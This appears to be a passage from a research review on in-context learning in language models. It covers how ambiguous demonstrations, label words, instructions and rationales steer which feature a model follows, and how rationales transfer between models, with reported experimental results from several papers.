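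The base model may also have been bad at detecting entailment. Si and colleagues chose these two models mainly because smaller ones often did no better than chance on such tasks. Even when they changed half the examples so that only entailment fitted them all, the base model's average score for entailment reached at most 53.2%. It may therefore have seemed to prefer other features partly because it could not use entailment. The instruction-tuned model evidently could. Si and colleagues suggest that its extra training had included similar tasks, which would also have made entailment a more familiar feature.

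### Four ways to change the preference

Si and colleagues then tried to steer each model towards one of the two features. They made one change to the prompt at a time:

- **Label words:** they replaced 1 and 0 with words that fit the intended feature, such as "short" and "long". Where no single words would do, they added a brief question, such as "Uppercase words?", and used "yes" and "no".
- **Instruction:** they began the prompt with a description of the feature and the meaning of each label.
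- **Rationale:** after the text of each example and before its label, they inserted a fixed sentence about the intended feature, such as "The review is shorter than 40 words. Therefore, the answer is 1."
- **Disambiguating examples:** they changed eight of the 16 examples to cases where the features disagreed and the label followed the intended one.

The next table gives the starting scores for the intended feature and the average change in percentage points. The averages for the default feature leave out reviews because both models already followed sentiment very closely.

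| Change to the prompt | Towards default, base | Towards default, instruction-tuned | Towards alternative, base | Towards alternative, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Rationale | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

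Instructions had almost no effect on the base model, which had never learned to follow them, but rationales and label words worked on both models. The largest average effect was in the instruction-tuned model, where rationales for the alternative feature raised the score from 30.5% to 64.3%. The model still gave the other answer in more than a third of cases.

In that model, naming the alternative feature in a sentence or a pair of words worked better on average than giving eight examples that proved it was the intended one. An ideal learner would be unlikely to behave this way. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting may work partly by recognition, since a model can recognise a known task from its name even when the examples fit more than one task.

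Because every demonstration has a sentence about the feature before its label, the model also writes such a sentence about the test case before it answers. A rationale can therefore help both by identifying the feature and by getting the model to state the feature's value for the new text. Label words only identify the feature, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Rationales did worst in the base model on sentence pairs, where sentences about word overlap lowered its score for overlap from 69.5% to exactly 50.0%. A model that gives every case the same label would also score 50.0%, so the rationales may have stopped the model from distinguishing between cases at all. If so, the model failed to use the rationales and did not shift from overlap towards entailment.

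### Why some preferences resisted

The results varied widely between the features included in the averages. The following table shows how often the instruction-tuned model followed each alternative feature of the reviews instead of sentiment.

| Alternative to sentiment | No change | Label words | Instruction | Rationale | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
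| Length | 1.4% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| Capitals | 1.6% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% | 2.0% |

Nearly any intervention overcame the model's strong preference for sentiment over topic, but the model never followed punctuation on a majority of test cases. When half of the 16 examples contradicted sentiment, the sentiment rule did no better than chance on them, while the punctuation rule fitted all 16. The model still followed sentiment on 98.0% of the test cases.

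This is far from how an ideal learner would behave. In the earlier odds calculation for a pair of rules, a single disambiguating example multiplied the odds for the neglected rule by 19, so eight would multiply them by about 17 billion. Either the model started with an extreme bias against punctuation, or it could not infer a rule about punctuation from these examples at all.

Si and colleagues found that features related to meaning, such as genre, were the easiest to steer models towards. On sentence pairs, label words raised the instruction-tuned model's score for genre from 34.1% to 96.6% but lowered its score for word overlap from 39.2% to 36.1%. Si and colleagues suspect that models have trouble recognising some features. Checking word overlap requires comparing every word of one sentence with the words of another, and counting to 40 in a review is also an unusual task.

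The strength of the competing feature seems to matter as well as difficulty. With the same kind of sentence about 40 words, the instruction-tuned model followed length on 96.4% of the online comments, compared with 57.4% of the reviews. The model could evidently use length, but on reviews length had to compete with sentiment, whereas on comments the model had started with no strong preference for toxicity. The comparison is not exact, because the comments and reviews may differ in how easy their lengths are to judge.

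A strong preference for one feature is also not enough to stop the model from switching to another. The model favoured sentiment over topic by more than 12 to 1 and still switched completely to topic. It seems to have resisted switching only when it both strongly preferred the original feature and had to switch to one that rarely defines a task, such as a review's last character. Sorting texts by topic is common, so a model that has met it in training can switch to it easily. This explanation fits the recognition account, but it remains a hypothesis.

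A weak preference can also make a model easy to steer in an unwanted direction. With rationales about race, the instruction-tuned model sorted 92.6% of comments by the race they mentioned, up from 49.1% without them. Rationales about toxicity, the task the dataset was made for, raised its average score on toxicity only from 45.9% to 60.6%.

All these figures come from two models several generations out of date, tested on four tasks with two labels each. They are good evidence that the models had preferences and that the effects of interventions differed by feature, but they are little guide to which features a current model would resist.

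### People and models on the same tasks

Tamkin and colleagues asked whether people cope with ambiguous examples better than models do. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, consists of short templated sentences such as "The researcher is in the museum". Each sentence has two features, here a human subject and an indoor location, and the task is to output X or Y according to one of them. The other two pairs of features are a religious leader with the gender of a pronoun, and a proper noun with a negation.

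The letters X and Y are unrelated to the features and are reassigned at random between prompts. A model can't find the right answer from the format or the set of labels, so success suggests that it has used the pairing of inputs and labels. In that respect, the benchmark avoids the weakness of tests with random labels.

One experiment tested the effect of instructions by showing people and models two examples, one labelled "X" and one labelled "Y", whose labels could be explained by either feature. An informative instruction named the feature, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal and 'Y' otherwise". An uninformative one replaced the feature's name with "category withheld". Each model answered 720 prompts of each type. The researchers recruited a new participant for every prompt so that people could not learn from one prompt to the next.

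With the informative instruction, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. Text-Davinci-002 and its successor Text-Davinci-003 came close, but the other models did relatively poorly, including similarly sized models that weren't trained on human feedback and smaller models that were. With the uninformative instruction, people and many models were right about half the time, as expected. On negation, however, people scored 100% without being told the feature. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people find negation especially salient. If so, people also prefer some features over others, and in this case their preference happened to match the intended task.

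In the other experiment, people and models had to infer from examples which feature determined the labels. They predicted a sentence's label, saw the correct one, and went on to the next sentence, for up to 20 sentences. Both features varied, so the examples would eventually show which one mattered. The experiment compared people and models with an ideal learner that answers at random until the examples have ruled out one feature and is always right afterwards.

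A short calculation shows how soon that should happen. After one labelled sentence, each feature fits with one assignment of letters. A further sentence settles the matter if exactly one of the two features has changed. If the features vary independently, with each value equally likely, this happens half the time, so the probability that n examples are still ambiguous is:

P(still ambiguous) = (1/2)^(n−1)

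That is 1 in 16 after five examples and about 1 in 500 after ten, so an ideal learner would need only a handful.

Every model fell well short of the ideal learner. Text-Davinci-002 did best and clearly outperformed the human participants, who did about as well as two models trained without human feedback. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this result superhuman, because the participants were one sample of online workers who may have become tired or distracted over 20 sentences. Most spent between four and eight minutes on the task and did not seem to be guessing.

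Size alone did not produce this ability. Among the models without human-feedback training, the smaller Curie did better than the larger Davinci. Human-feedback training made Curie worse and Davinci much better. The best results came from combining a large model with this training, although the training was meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to resolve ambiguous examples. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's training data had included prompts that paired vague instructions with a few examples, which could teach a model to use the examples to work out what the instruction meant.

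They tested a version of this idea by fine-tuning Davinci on 272 AmbiBench prompts, 68 from each of four tasks, and evaluating it on the two remaining tasks, whose features had not appeared in the fine-tuning. Both features varied in the training prompts, so the model had to use the examples where the two features disagreed. The fine-tuned model closed the gap with Text-Davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples.

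Tamkin and colleagues strengthened this result with a control, in which they fine-tuned Davinci on prompts where only one feature varied. For instance, the subject might be a person or an animal while the location was always indoors. These prompts had the same format and kinds of sentences but gave no practice in choosing between two features. The control models did not improve.

It seems that a model can learn a general way of handling ambiguity, but needs training examples with competing features to do so. Without such training, a model can keep following sentiment even when half the labels contradict it, as Si and colleagues found in their punctuation experiments. It is unclear whether training on AmbiBench would help in that case, because its sentences all come from templates, each has only two candidate features, and all the features concern meaning. Tamkin and colleagues deliberately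 excluded capitals and full stops, which are similar to the features that Si and colleagues found hardest to teach.

### How much evidence an example carries

The 2026 comparison of ambiguous and identifying examples approaches the same problem through the choice of demonstrations. In the sports task described earlier, identifying examples helped two Qwen models much more than ambiguous ones did. The experiment appears in both *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, from March, and *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, from October. The two papers have the same three authors and identical tables for it, so the second reports the same results again rather than replicating them.

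For each task, Tong and colleagues made a pool of ten ambiguous pairs and a pool of ten identifying pairs. For each random seed, they generated 100 prompts with two, four or eight pairs from one pool, and averaged the results over five seeds. A prompt with eight pairs contains most of its pool, so different seeds produce very similar prompts. The averages are reasonably precise for these pairs, but ten other pairs of the same kind could give different results.

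The papers explain the results with different theories. In the March version, Tong and colleagues prove a bound of roughly this form:

error on a new prompt ≤ constant × κ^(L²) × largest error on the prompts seen in pretraining

Here κ is greater than 1 and grows as the new prompt becomes less like the pretraining prompts. L measures how sharply the error can change along a path from the new prompt to a pretraining prompt. Ambiguous examples should make L large, because replacing one pair can switch the most plausible rule from "capital" to "largest city" and so change the answer. L should be small when the examples identify the rule, because that rule remains the best explanation after a small change.

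This bound captures the idea that an ambiguous prompt is fragile, but it is hard to use for prediction. It is an upper limit, so a large L allows a large error but does not imply one. Tong and colleagues also did not measure L for the sports prompts. Any difference in the expected direction would have agreed with the theory.

The October version uses the theory outlined earlier, in which the constant α sets how fast the ideal predictor's error falls. For a competing task t and the true task t*, it is the average evidence per example:

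α = average of log [ P(output | input, t*) ÷ P(output | input, t) ]

The fraction is the likelihood ratio from the odds calculation, so ambiguous examples contribute nothing to α.

Tong and colleagues tested this account on a problem where they could calculate α exactly. The inputs were pairs of numbers from 0 to 16, and the possible tasks were addition, subtraction and multiplication, with results that wrap around at 17. Addition was the true task. The pair (0, 0) is ambiguous, since all three operations give 0. For 242 of the other pairs, the operations give three different results. They mixed the two kinds of example in different proportions and made 5% of the outputs wrong.

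On an identifying pair, the correct sum has a probability of 0.95 if the task is addition. If the task is subtraction, that sum is one of 16 possible errors and has a probability of 0.05 ÷ 16, or about 0.003. The likelihood ratio is therefore 304, and its natural logarithm is 5.72. Occasionally an error produces the answer that subtraction would give, which counts against addition by the same amount. The average log ratio is therefore 5.72 × (0.95 − 0.003), or about 5.41. If only a quarter of the examples are identifying, α falls to 1.35.

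The table compares the average error of an exact Bayesian calculation with that of each of five small transformers trained to infer the task from examples. For the Bayesian calculation, the error is the probability it still assigns to the wrong tasks.

| Identifying examples in the mix | Learner | 1 example | 4 examples | 16 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Bayesian | 50% | 22% | 1.2% | Nearly 0 |
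| 25% | Trained transformers | 66% | 56% | 29% | 4.8% |
| 100% | Bayesian | 4.1% | 0.03% | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |
| 100% | Trained transformers | 50% | 18% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

The transformers improved with more examples, and faster when more of the examples were identifying, as the theory predicts. But they were much less efficient than the Bayesian learner. When all the examples were identifying, the Bayesian learner's error fell to 4.1% after one example, while the transformers' error was still 18% after four. Some of the shortfall with mixed examples may come from the transformers' training, which used all pairs of numbers equally often and so rarely included (0, 0).

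Tong and colleagues conclude that in the sports and company prompts too, examples that identify the task have an advantage because of the information they give about it, rather than because of the number of examples. The arithmetic makes this more plausible but can't establish it, because nobody knows α for a pair such as a country and its sport. That value depends on which other rules the model assigns probability to, and how much.

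A further experiment tested the prediction that copies of one instruction count as a single piece of evidence, while independently written versions each add evidence. Tong and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic prompts whose examples were all (0, 0), so that only the instructions could identify the task. After training on prompts with varying numbers of distinct instructions, the models responded to the number of distinct versions but not detectably to the number of copies. Each additional version shifted the log-odds by only about 0.0003, whereas a single matching instruction should shift an ideal learner's log-odds by about 1.3.

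By that standard, the template rationales that Si and colleagues repeated under their examples should add little after the first one. Yet when the aim was to promote the alternative feature, these rationales had a larger average effect on the instruction-tuned model than eight disambiguating examples did. Part of that effect probably came from having the model describe the new text before labelling it, which counting the evidence in the prompt does not account for.

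## Rationales added to demonstrations in a prompt

The rationales in Si and colleagues' prompts may have worked by naming the feature, by getting the model to describe the new text before answering, or both. Changing the order of rationale and answer helps to separate these effects, because each word a language model writes can depend only on the text before it. A rationale can therefore influence the answer it accompanies only if it comes first, though it can influence later cases in either order.

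The complaint about cold soup looks like this in the two formats:

| Format | Demonstration |
|---|---|
| Rationale first | "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us." This is about a restaurant, so the label is 0. |
| Answer first | "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us." The label is 0, because this is about a restaurant. |

Let D stand for all the demonstrations in a prompt, x for the new review, y for its label and r for the model's rationale about it. The model then works in one of two orders:

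rationale first: choose r given D and x, then choose y given D, x and r

answer first: choose y given D and x, then choose r given D, x and y

In the answer-first format, the model writes its rationale r after its answer y, so r cannot affect y. The rationales in the demonstrations D still can, so any improvement over a prompt without rationales must come from reading them. If the rationale-first format improves results further, that suggests the model also benefits from writing a rationale for the new case before answering.

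Writing the reason before the answer is risky because a bad start can mislead the model. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) examined two small reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before they answer. When the first step was wrong, the final answer was usually wrong too. This is only a correlation, and a question too hard for the model could cause both errors.

### Reasons about a text

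Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared the two formats on three tasks. In the first, a synthetic task, the model read sentences such as "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and "Danielle is a student", mixed with similar sentences about other people, and had to say who hangs out with a student. The second used HotpotQA questions, which require combining information from two paragraphs, and added two misleading paragraphs. The third was natural language inference, in which the model had to say whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The prompts for the three tasks contained 16, 6 and 32 demonstrations, and each test set had 250 cases.

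The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the order no rationale / answer first / rationale first. InstructGPT is an earlier instruction-trained version of GPT-3, and OPT is an open model of similar size from Meta.

| Model | Synthetic questions | HotpotQA | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 / 40.2 / 29.6 | 49.7 / 43.3 / 52.6 | 44.0 / 43.4 / 39.3 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5 / 51.3 / 47.1 | 49.1 / 48.7 / 54.1 | 43.3 / 48.7 / 40.4 |
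| InstructGPT | 54.8 / 53.6 / 58.5 | 53.2 / 51.5 / 58.2 | 56.8 / 59.4 / 41.8 |
| Text-Davinci-002 | 72.0 / 81.1 / 86.9 | 77.7 / 77.2 / 82.4 | 69.1 / 69.4 / 75.6 |

Rationales did not reliably help the first three models. Putting them first lowered InstructGPT's accuracy by 15 points on inference and OPT's by 11 points on the synthetic questions. Only Text-Davinci-002 improved on all three tasks. On the synthetic questions it gained about 9 points in the answer-first format, which must have come from reading the rationales, and about 6 more in the rationale-first format. On the other two tasks it gained almost nothing unless the rationale came first. The gain on inference is uncertain because accuracy varied between the three sets of demonstrations by more than the gain itself.

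Ye and Durrett did not try to explain why Text-Davinci-002 behaved differently, because OpenAI had not published how it differed from InstructGPT. They pointed out that the large gains in earlier work came from program-like tasks such as adding integers, whereas their own tasks depend on the content of a text.

They also checked the models' own rationales. A rationale was factual if it agreed with the text, and consistent if the model's answer followed from it. In one factual but inconsistent case, InstructGPT correctly gave George Atzerodt's birth year as 1835 and Andrew Johnson's as 1808, then answered that Atzerodt was older. In a consistent but nonfactual case, it said a manga series had 64 chapters and answered "64", but the text gave that number for a different title.

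| Model and task | Format | Correct answers | Factual rationales | Consistent rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, synthetic | Rationale first | 30.0% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| OPT, synthetic | Answer first | 39.6% | 64.0% | 81.2% |
| InstructGPT, synthetic | Rationale first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| InstructGPT, synthetic | Answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | Rationale first | 62.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% |
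| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | Answer first | 54.0% | 69.2% | 82.0% |
| Text-Davinci-002, synthetic | Rationale first | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
| Text-Davinci-002, synthetic | Answer first | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% |

On the synthetic task, the kind of error depended on whether the answer or the rationale came first. When InstructGPT answered first, it nearly always wrote a rationale that supported its answer, but almost half of these rationales contradicted the text. When it wrote the rationale first, more of the rationales were factual, but over a third did not support the answer that followed. More than half of OPT's answers did not follow from its rationales. Putting a rationale first therefore lets it influence the answer but does not ensure that it will.

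A rationale written after the answer can't help the model reach it, but can still help someone check it. On the synthetic task, a false rationale in the answer-first format usually came with a wrong answer. Ye and Durrett therefore went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers in order and took the first one whose rationale matched the passage, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The check was easy because both sentences of a true rationale had to appear word for word in the passage, but few real tasks allow such a simple test.

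### A feature missing from the examples

Ye and Durrett's test cases were of the same kind as their demonstrations. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether rationales help a model apply a rule to a feature that was never the right one in its examples. The experiment gave four demonstrations of a game to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters that was trained only to predict text.

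In each game, the player earns a reward for choosing an object that is unique in colour, shape or texture, but does not know which of the three counts. The player first runs three experiments. In one, the player starts with three identical striped white squares, turns one pink and chooses it. If there is no reward, colour does not count. The other two experiments test shape and texture in the same way. In the final round, each of three objects is unique in a different respect, for example a solid purple ellipse, a solid green trapezoid and a striped green ellipse. If shape counted in the experiments, the right choice is the trapezoid.

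Only two of the three features counted in the four demonstrations, and the test used the third. Suppose the third was texture. The demonstrations then fit the general rule "choose the object that is unique in whatever earned the reward". They also fit a narrower rule, "choose the unique colour if the colour experiment earned a reward, and otherwise the unique shape". The test distinguishes these rules, because a model following the narrower one would choose the object with the unique shape instead of the one with the unique texture.

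Lampinen and colleagues compared five kinds of prompt:

- demonstrations with no rationales
- an explanation after each round, saying what the result showed about the feature that counts
- step-by-step reasoning before the final choice
- both explanations and reasoning
- a general instruction at the start of each game, saying that the player must choose an object that is unique in the "correct" dimension

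Without rationales, the model had some success in new games where one of the two familiar features mattered, but it did not generalise to the missing feature. Adding either explanations or reasoning substantially improved its average performance on the missing feature, and using both gave the most reliable results. The instruction may also have helped a little, so a rationale may not be strictly necessary. The researchers held out each feature in turn, and the model did better when the missing feature was texture than when it was colour or shape.

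Two controls make the result more convincing. The researchers chose the best of ten prompts for each condition using 20 games in which only the two familiar features counted, so they did not select prompts for success on the missing one. In another test, they added a fourth object, not unique in any respect, to the final round. Performance fell somewhat but stayed far above the 25% expected from guessing.

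The quality of the examples also mattered. In one variation, the demonstrations stopped experimenting as soon as they found the right feature. When texture was held out, this meant that no example tried texture or included more than one failed experiment. The model then did much worse on texture, even with rationales.

At test time, the model wrote its own explanations and reasoning. An explanation written after an experiment could not change that experiment, but it was in the prompt when the model made its final choice. The model could therefore have generalised because the demonstrations described the task better, or because its own explanations put the results of its experiments into words. None of the five conditions used fluent but irrelevant rationales, so the study also cannot show how much the content of the rationales mattered. Lampinen and colleagues made that comparison for agents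 trained on rationales.

### Form and content

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether a rationale's content matters by writing demonstrations whose reasoning made no sense. In one problem, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42 and they ate 35, and the task is to find how many are left. A valid rationale adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one subtracts 32 from 42 to find that the sister had 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. Only its logic is wrong. It still starts from the right facts, stays on the subject, proceeds in a sensible order and ends with the correct answer.

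The researchers replaced the reasoning in all eight demonstrations and tested the prompt on 800 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They also disrupted other properties of the valid rationales, such as the order of the steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Flan-PaLM is a Google model whose training included problems of this kind with worked steps.

| Rationales in the demonstrations | Answer shown | Text-Davinci-002 | Text-Davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
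|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 15.4 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Valid | Correct | 48.5 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid | Correct in seven of eight | 39.5 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
| Words and numbers out of order | Correct | 23.1 | 31.0 | 64.2 |
| Wording from another problem | Correct | 32.8 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Different numbers | Wrong | 27.5 | 47.2 | 64.6 |
| Different wording and numbers | Wrong | 11.0 | 16.2 | 64.5 |

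Wang and colleagues say that invalid rationales achieve over 80–90% of the performance of valid ones. For Text-Davinci-002 on these problems, that percentage is the ratio of the two scores, 39.5 and 48.5. But the model scored 15.4 with no rationales, so valid rationales added 33 points and invalid ones added 24, or 73% as much. The models also didn't copy the invalid reasoning, and almost all their correct answers came from sound steps.

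Wang and colleagues see no strong connection between the validity of the demonstrations and the quality of the answers, partly because the invalid prompt sometimes succeeded where the valid one failed. Text-Davinci-002 solved 134 problems only with the valid prompt and 62 only with the invalid one. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so valid reasoning did help this model, though less than one might expect.

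Relevance and order seem to matter more, but the evidence for relevance is partly confounded. When the researchers replaced the numbers in a rationale, the final answer changed too, so Leah's problem, for example, ended with 21 instead of 39. The two lowest rows of the table therefore combine an irrelevant rationale with a wrong answer. The row with wording from another problem is a cleaner test because the answer stayed correct. In that row, Text-Davinci-002 lost nearly 16 points and Text-Davinci-003 lost fewer than 3.

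Flan-PaLM scored about 64% with any rationale, however garbled, and 22% with none. It seems to have recognised from the demonstrations that it should write out steps, which it had already learned to do, rather than learned how to do so from the rationales. Good results with invalid rationales are therefore weak evidence about whether models can learn from a rationale's content, for the same reason that random labels are a weak test of learning from labels.

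Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, found a task on which content mattered a great deal. They divided rationales into symbols (such as numbers and names), patterns (such as equations) and the remaining text, and changed one component at a time. Most of their experiments used the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, the model on which Flan-PaLM is based. PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K was 24.4% when the rationales contained false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7, compared with 27.4% with correct rationales and 10.1% with none. Using false equations is a milder change than the nonsense Wang and colleagues wrote, because the method is still right.

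In the task where content mattered, the model judged whether a sentence about sport was plausible. One example says that the basketball player Jamal Murray "was perfect from the line". The rationale names the player's sport, then the sport the action belongs to, and the sentence is plausible if they match. Accuracy was 71.1% without rationales and 93.7% with correct ones. It fell to 46.0% when the demonstrations named the wrong sport for the action, such as soccer instead of basketball. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the false statements confused the model about the task, since it no longer connected the player with the action.

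How clearly the question shows what to do may explain the difference between the tasks. The task is clear in a mathematics problem, so a model that can do arithmetic needs little help from the demonstrations. The need to compare two sports is less obvious, and a false rationale obscures it. In an ambiguous set of reviews, the rationale may be the only sign of whether the labels mean sentiment or topic. The template sentences in Si and colleagues' prompts had much the same form whichever feature they named, yet on average they moved the models towards that feature, so form alone can't explain the effect.

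### Altered reasoning in newer models

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) altered the reasoning in fine-tuning data rather than in a prompt's demonstrations, and found that deleting, inserting or shuffling steps lowered accuracy far more than changing the content within them. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect of order in prompts.

Other researchers change a step in the reasoning about the question the model is answering. Suppose someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more, but a step is changed to "she buys 7 and now has 12." *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which relates the role of such steps to task difficulty, distinguishes three responses. The model can ignore the change and answer 8, point out the mistake and correct it, or carry it forward and answer 12. Only the last response shows that the altered step determined the answer.

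A final line stating the answer can make it hard to tell what the steps contribute. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions and then asked for the answer. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, introducing errors into the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points if the solution ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points without that line. Garcia also gave models correct steps followed by a wrong final line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%.

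Seven of the eight invalid rationales in Wang and colleagues' mathematics prompt ended with the correct answer, which might explain part of the prompt's success. But Garcia's models were given a solution to the question at hand, and they may respond differently to a demonstration. The explanation also fits Text-Davinci-003 poorly, since that model still scored 47.2% after demonstrations with different numbers and wrong answers.

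### Passing a rationale to another model

If a rationale describes the problem rather than one model's peculiarities, it should lead other models to the same conclusion. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, tested this with five reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took the reasoning one model had written about a question, used a separate model to remove any explicit statement of the answer, and put the result where another model would normally write its own reasoning. Garcia's results show that removing the answer is necessary, at least for small models. The filtered reasoning may still contain a calculation from which the answer is easy to read off.

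On 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which ask for a clinical value based on a patient's notes, shared reasoning raised the average agreement between pairs of models from 25% to as much as 66%. In a second task, which is closer to the problem of ambiguous examples, the models saw five input-output pairs and had to state the instruction that connected them. Agreement rose only from 54% to 62%, although this score measures how similar two answers are rather than whether they are identical.

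The effect on accuracy depended on who had written the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MedCalc-Bench.

| Answering model | No reasoning | Its own reasoning | Reasoning from Nemotron (1.5B) | Reasoning from GPT-OSS (20B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron (1.5B) | 10 | 14 | 14 | 26 |
| OpenThinker (7B) | 18 | 24 | 15 | 44 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 45 | 43 | 24 | 43 |
| QwQ (32B) | 36 | 38 | 30 | 40 |
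| DAPO (32B) | 38 | 41 | 34 | 44 |

With only 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but the large ones are clear. OpenThinker got 44% right with GPT-OSS's reasoning and 24% with its own. GPT-OSS fell from 43% to 24% when it used reasoning from Nemotron, a much weaker model, and would have done better with no reasoning.

Models don't always use a rationale they are given, even a correct one. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, gave three reasoning models correct solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. The models sometimes ignored the solution and kept reasoning, often to a wrong answer.

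Agreement between models is good evidence for an answer only if they reached it separately. Suppose two models each answer 40% of questions correctly, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Both are right 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, and they give the same wrong answer 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 10 = 3.6% of the time. So when they agree, they are right about 82% of the time (16 ÷ 19.6). If both models instead follow the same rationale, which leads to the correct answer 40% of the time, they always agree, and the answer they agree on is still right only 40% of the time.

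The results on MedCalc-Bench resemble the second case. The five models averaged no more than 40% correct in any condition, so they can't have agreed on the right answer more than 40% of the time. They agreed 66% of the time, so at least 26 percentage points of that agreement must have come from shared mistakes.

Pal and colleagues also found that agreement can rise without a gain in accuracy. They trained a small DeepSeek model on the medical questions by reinforcement learning, then passed its reasoning to the other five models. Their agreement rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy went from 30% to 29%. With a small Llama model, agreement rose from 25% to 46% and accuracy from 25% to 44%. When 15 researchers rated reasoning from four sources, their ratings followed agreement between models more closely than accuracy. Four sources are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a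 reason not to assume that a rationale is correct because it persuades both people and models.

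## The same examples read in a prompt and learned by training

A model may resolve the ambiguity in a set of reviews differently when it reads them in a prompt than when it is fine-tuned on them. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for such a difference in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022). They used the partial-exposure test, which separates learners that look for a one-feature rule from those that rely on similarity.

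### Rules and resemblance again

They began with small transformers trained from scratch on artificial stimuli. Each stimulus consisted of two lists of 32 numbers, one list per feature, so neither feature was easier to use than the other. Each input sequence contained twelve labelled stimuli followed by a query for the network to label.

To make the network store the examples in its weights, the researchers kept the label of each kind of stimulus fixed throughout training and made the twelve stimuli before the query irrelevant. In all ten training runs, the network then always gave the held-out combination the label the rule predicts.

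To test learning from context, the researchers first trained a network on sequences in which the labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so that it had to read the labels from the context. Then they put the partial-exposure examples in the context. This time the network divided its answers about equally between the two labels, as similarity predicts. The sequences also included examples with a third label, which a guessing network would have chosen as often as the other two. The result was the same whether or not the researchers repeated one example to balance the labels.

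Chan and colleagues argue that the preparatory training favoured neither strategy, because both could solve it. But the query always belonged to a kind of stimulus that was also in the context, so a network could always find the match and copy its label without needing a rule. Its reliance on similarity may therefore come from this training as much as from the design of transformers.

Large language models behaved differently. The researchers gave a model with 70 billion parameters a prompt in which a red triangle is "hib", a blue square is "fep" and a red square is "hib", with each example repeated six times in shuffled order. The model had to name a blue triangle. A rule about colour gives "fep", while similarity gives a tie. In a second version, shape determined the name. A model might prefer colour or shape regardless of the examples, so a control prompt left out the red square, which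 made both features fit:

rule tendency = share of answers that follow the predictive feature − share that follow the same feature in the control

The 70-billion-parameter model had a positive rule tendency for both colour and shape. It was smaller in a model with 7 billion parameters and close to zero in one with 1 billion. Label bias can't easily explain the large model's result, because the rule's answer was the rarer name in the prompt. But label bias could explain part of the effect of size if the smaller models had a stronger bias towards the more common name.

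Adding layers, attention heads or more kinds of stimulus did not make the networks trained on artificial stimuli generalise by rules. Chan and colleagues therefore trained a transformer on partial-exposure sequences in which the rule always gave the correct answer, with new stimuli and labels each time. This network followed the rule completely on sequences it had not seen.

They suggest that natural language has a similar structure, in which a few features often determine what comes next, and that only large models learn it. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn from its training data to look for rules in its context. It doesn't show that ordinary text has this effect, because the training sequences had the same form as the test.

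A later result also fits the effect of size. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes eight simple tasks in which the demonstration answers are all the same or follow a series such as 1, 2, 3, but the correct answer to the test question breaks the pattern. OLMo3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, tended to continue the pattern, and on a letter-counting task it scored close to 0% at every stage of pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter version did the underlying task more often, but could suddenly lose this ability during pretraining. A large model's use of rules may therefore depend partly on when its developer stopped training it.

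### Invented facts

Generalisation includes drawing conclusions from facts as well as sorting stimuli. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could do this with facts they had invented, so that it could not know them already. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on the facts or put them in its prompt. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts caused interference.

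| Training material | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 examples linking fictional celebrities to descriptions | Choose the name that fits a description, after training only on the name followed by the description | Prompt nearly perfect, fine-tuning close to zero |
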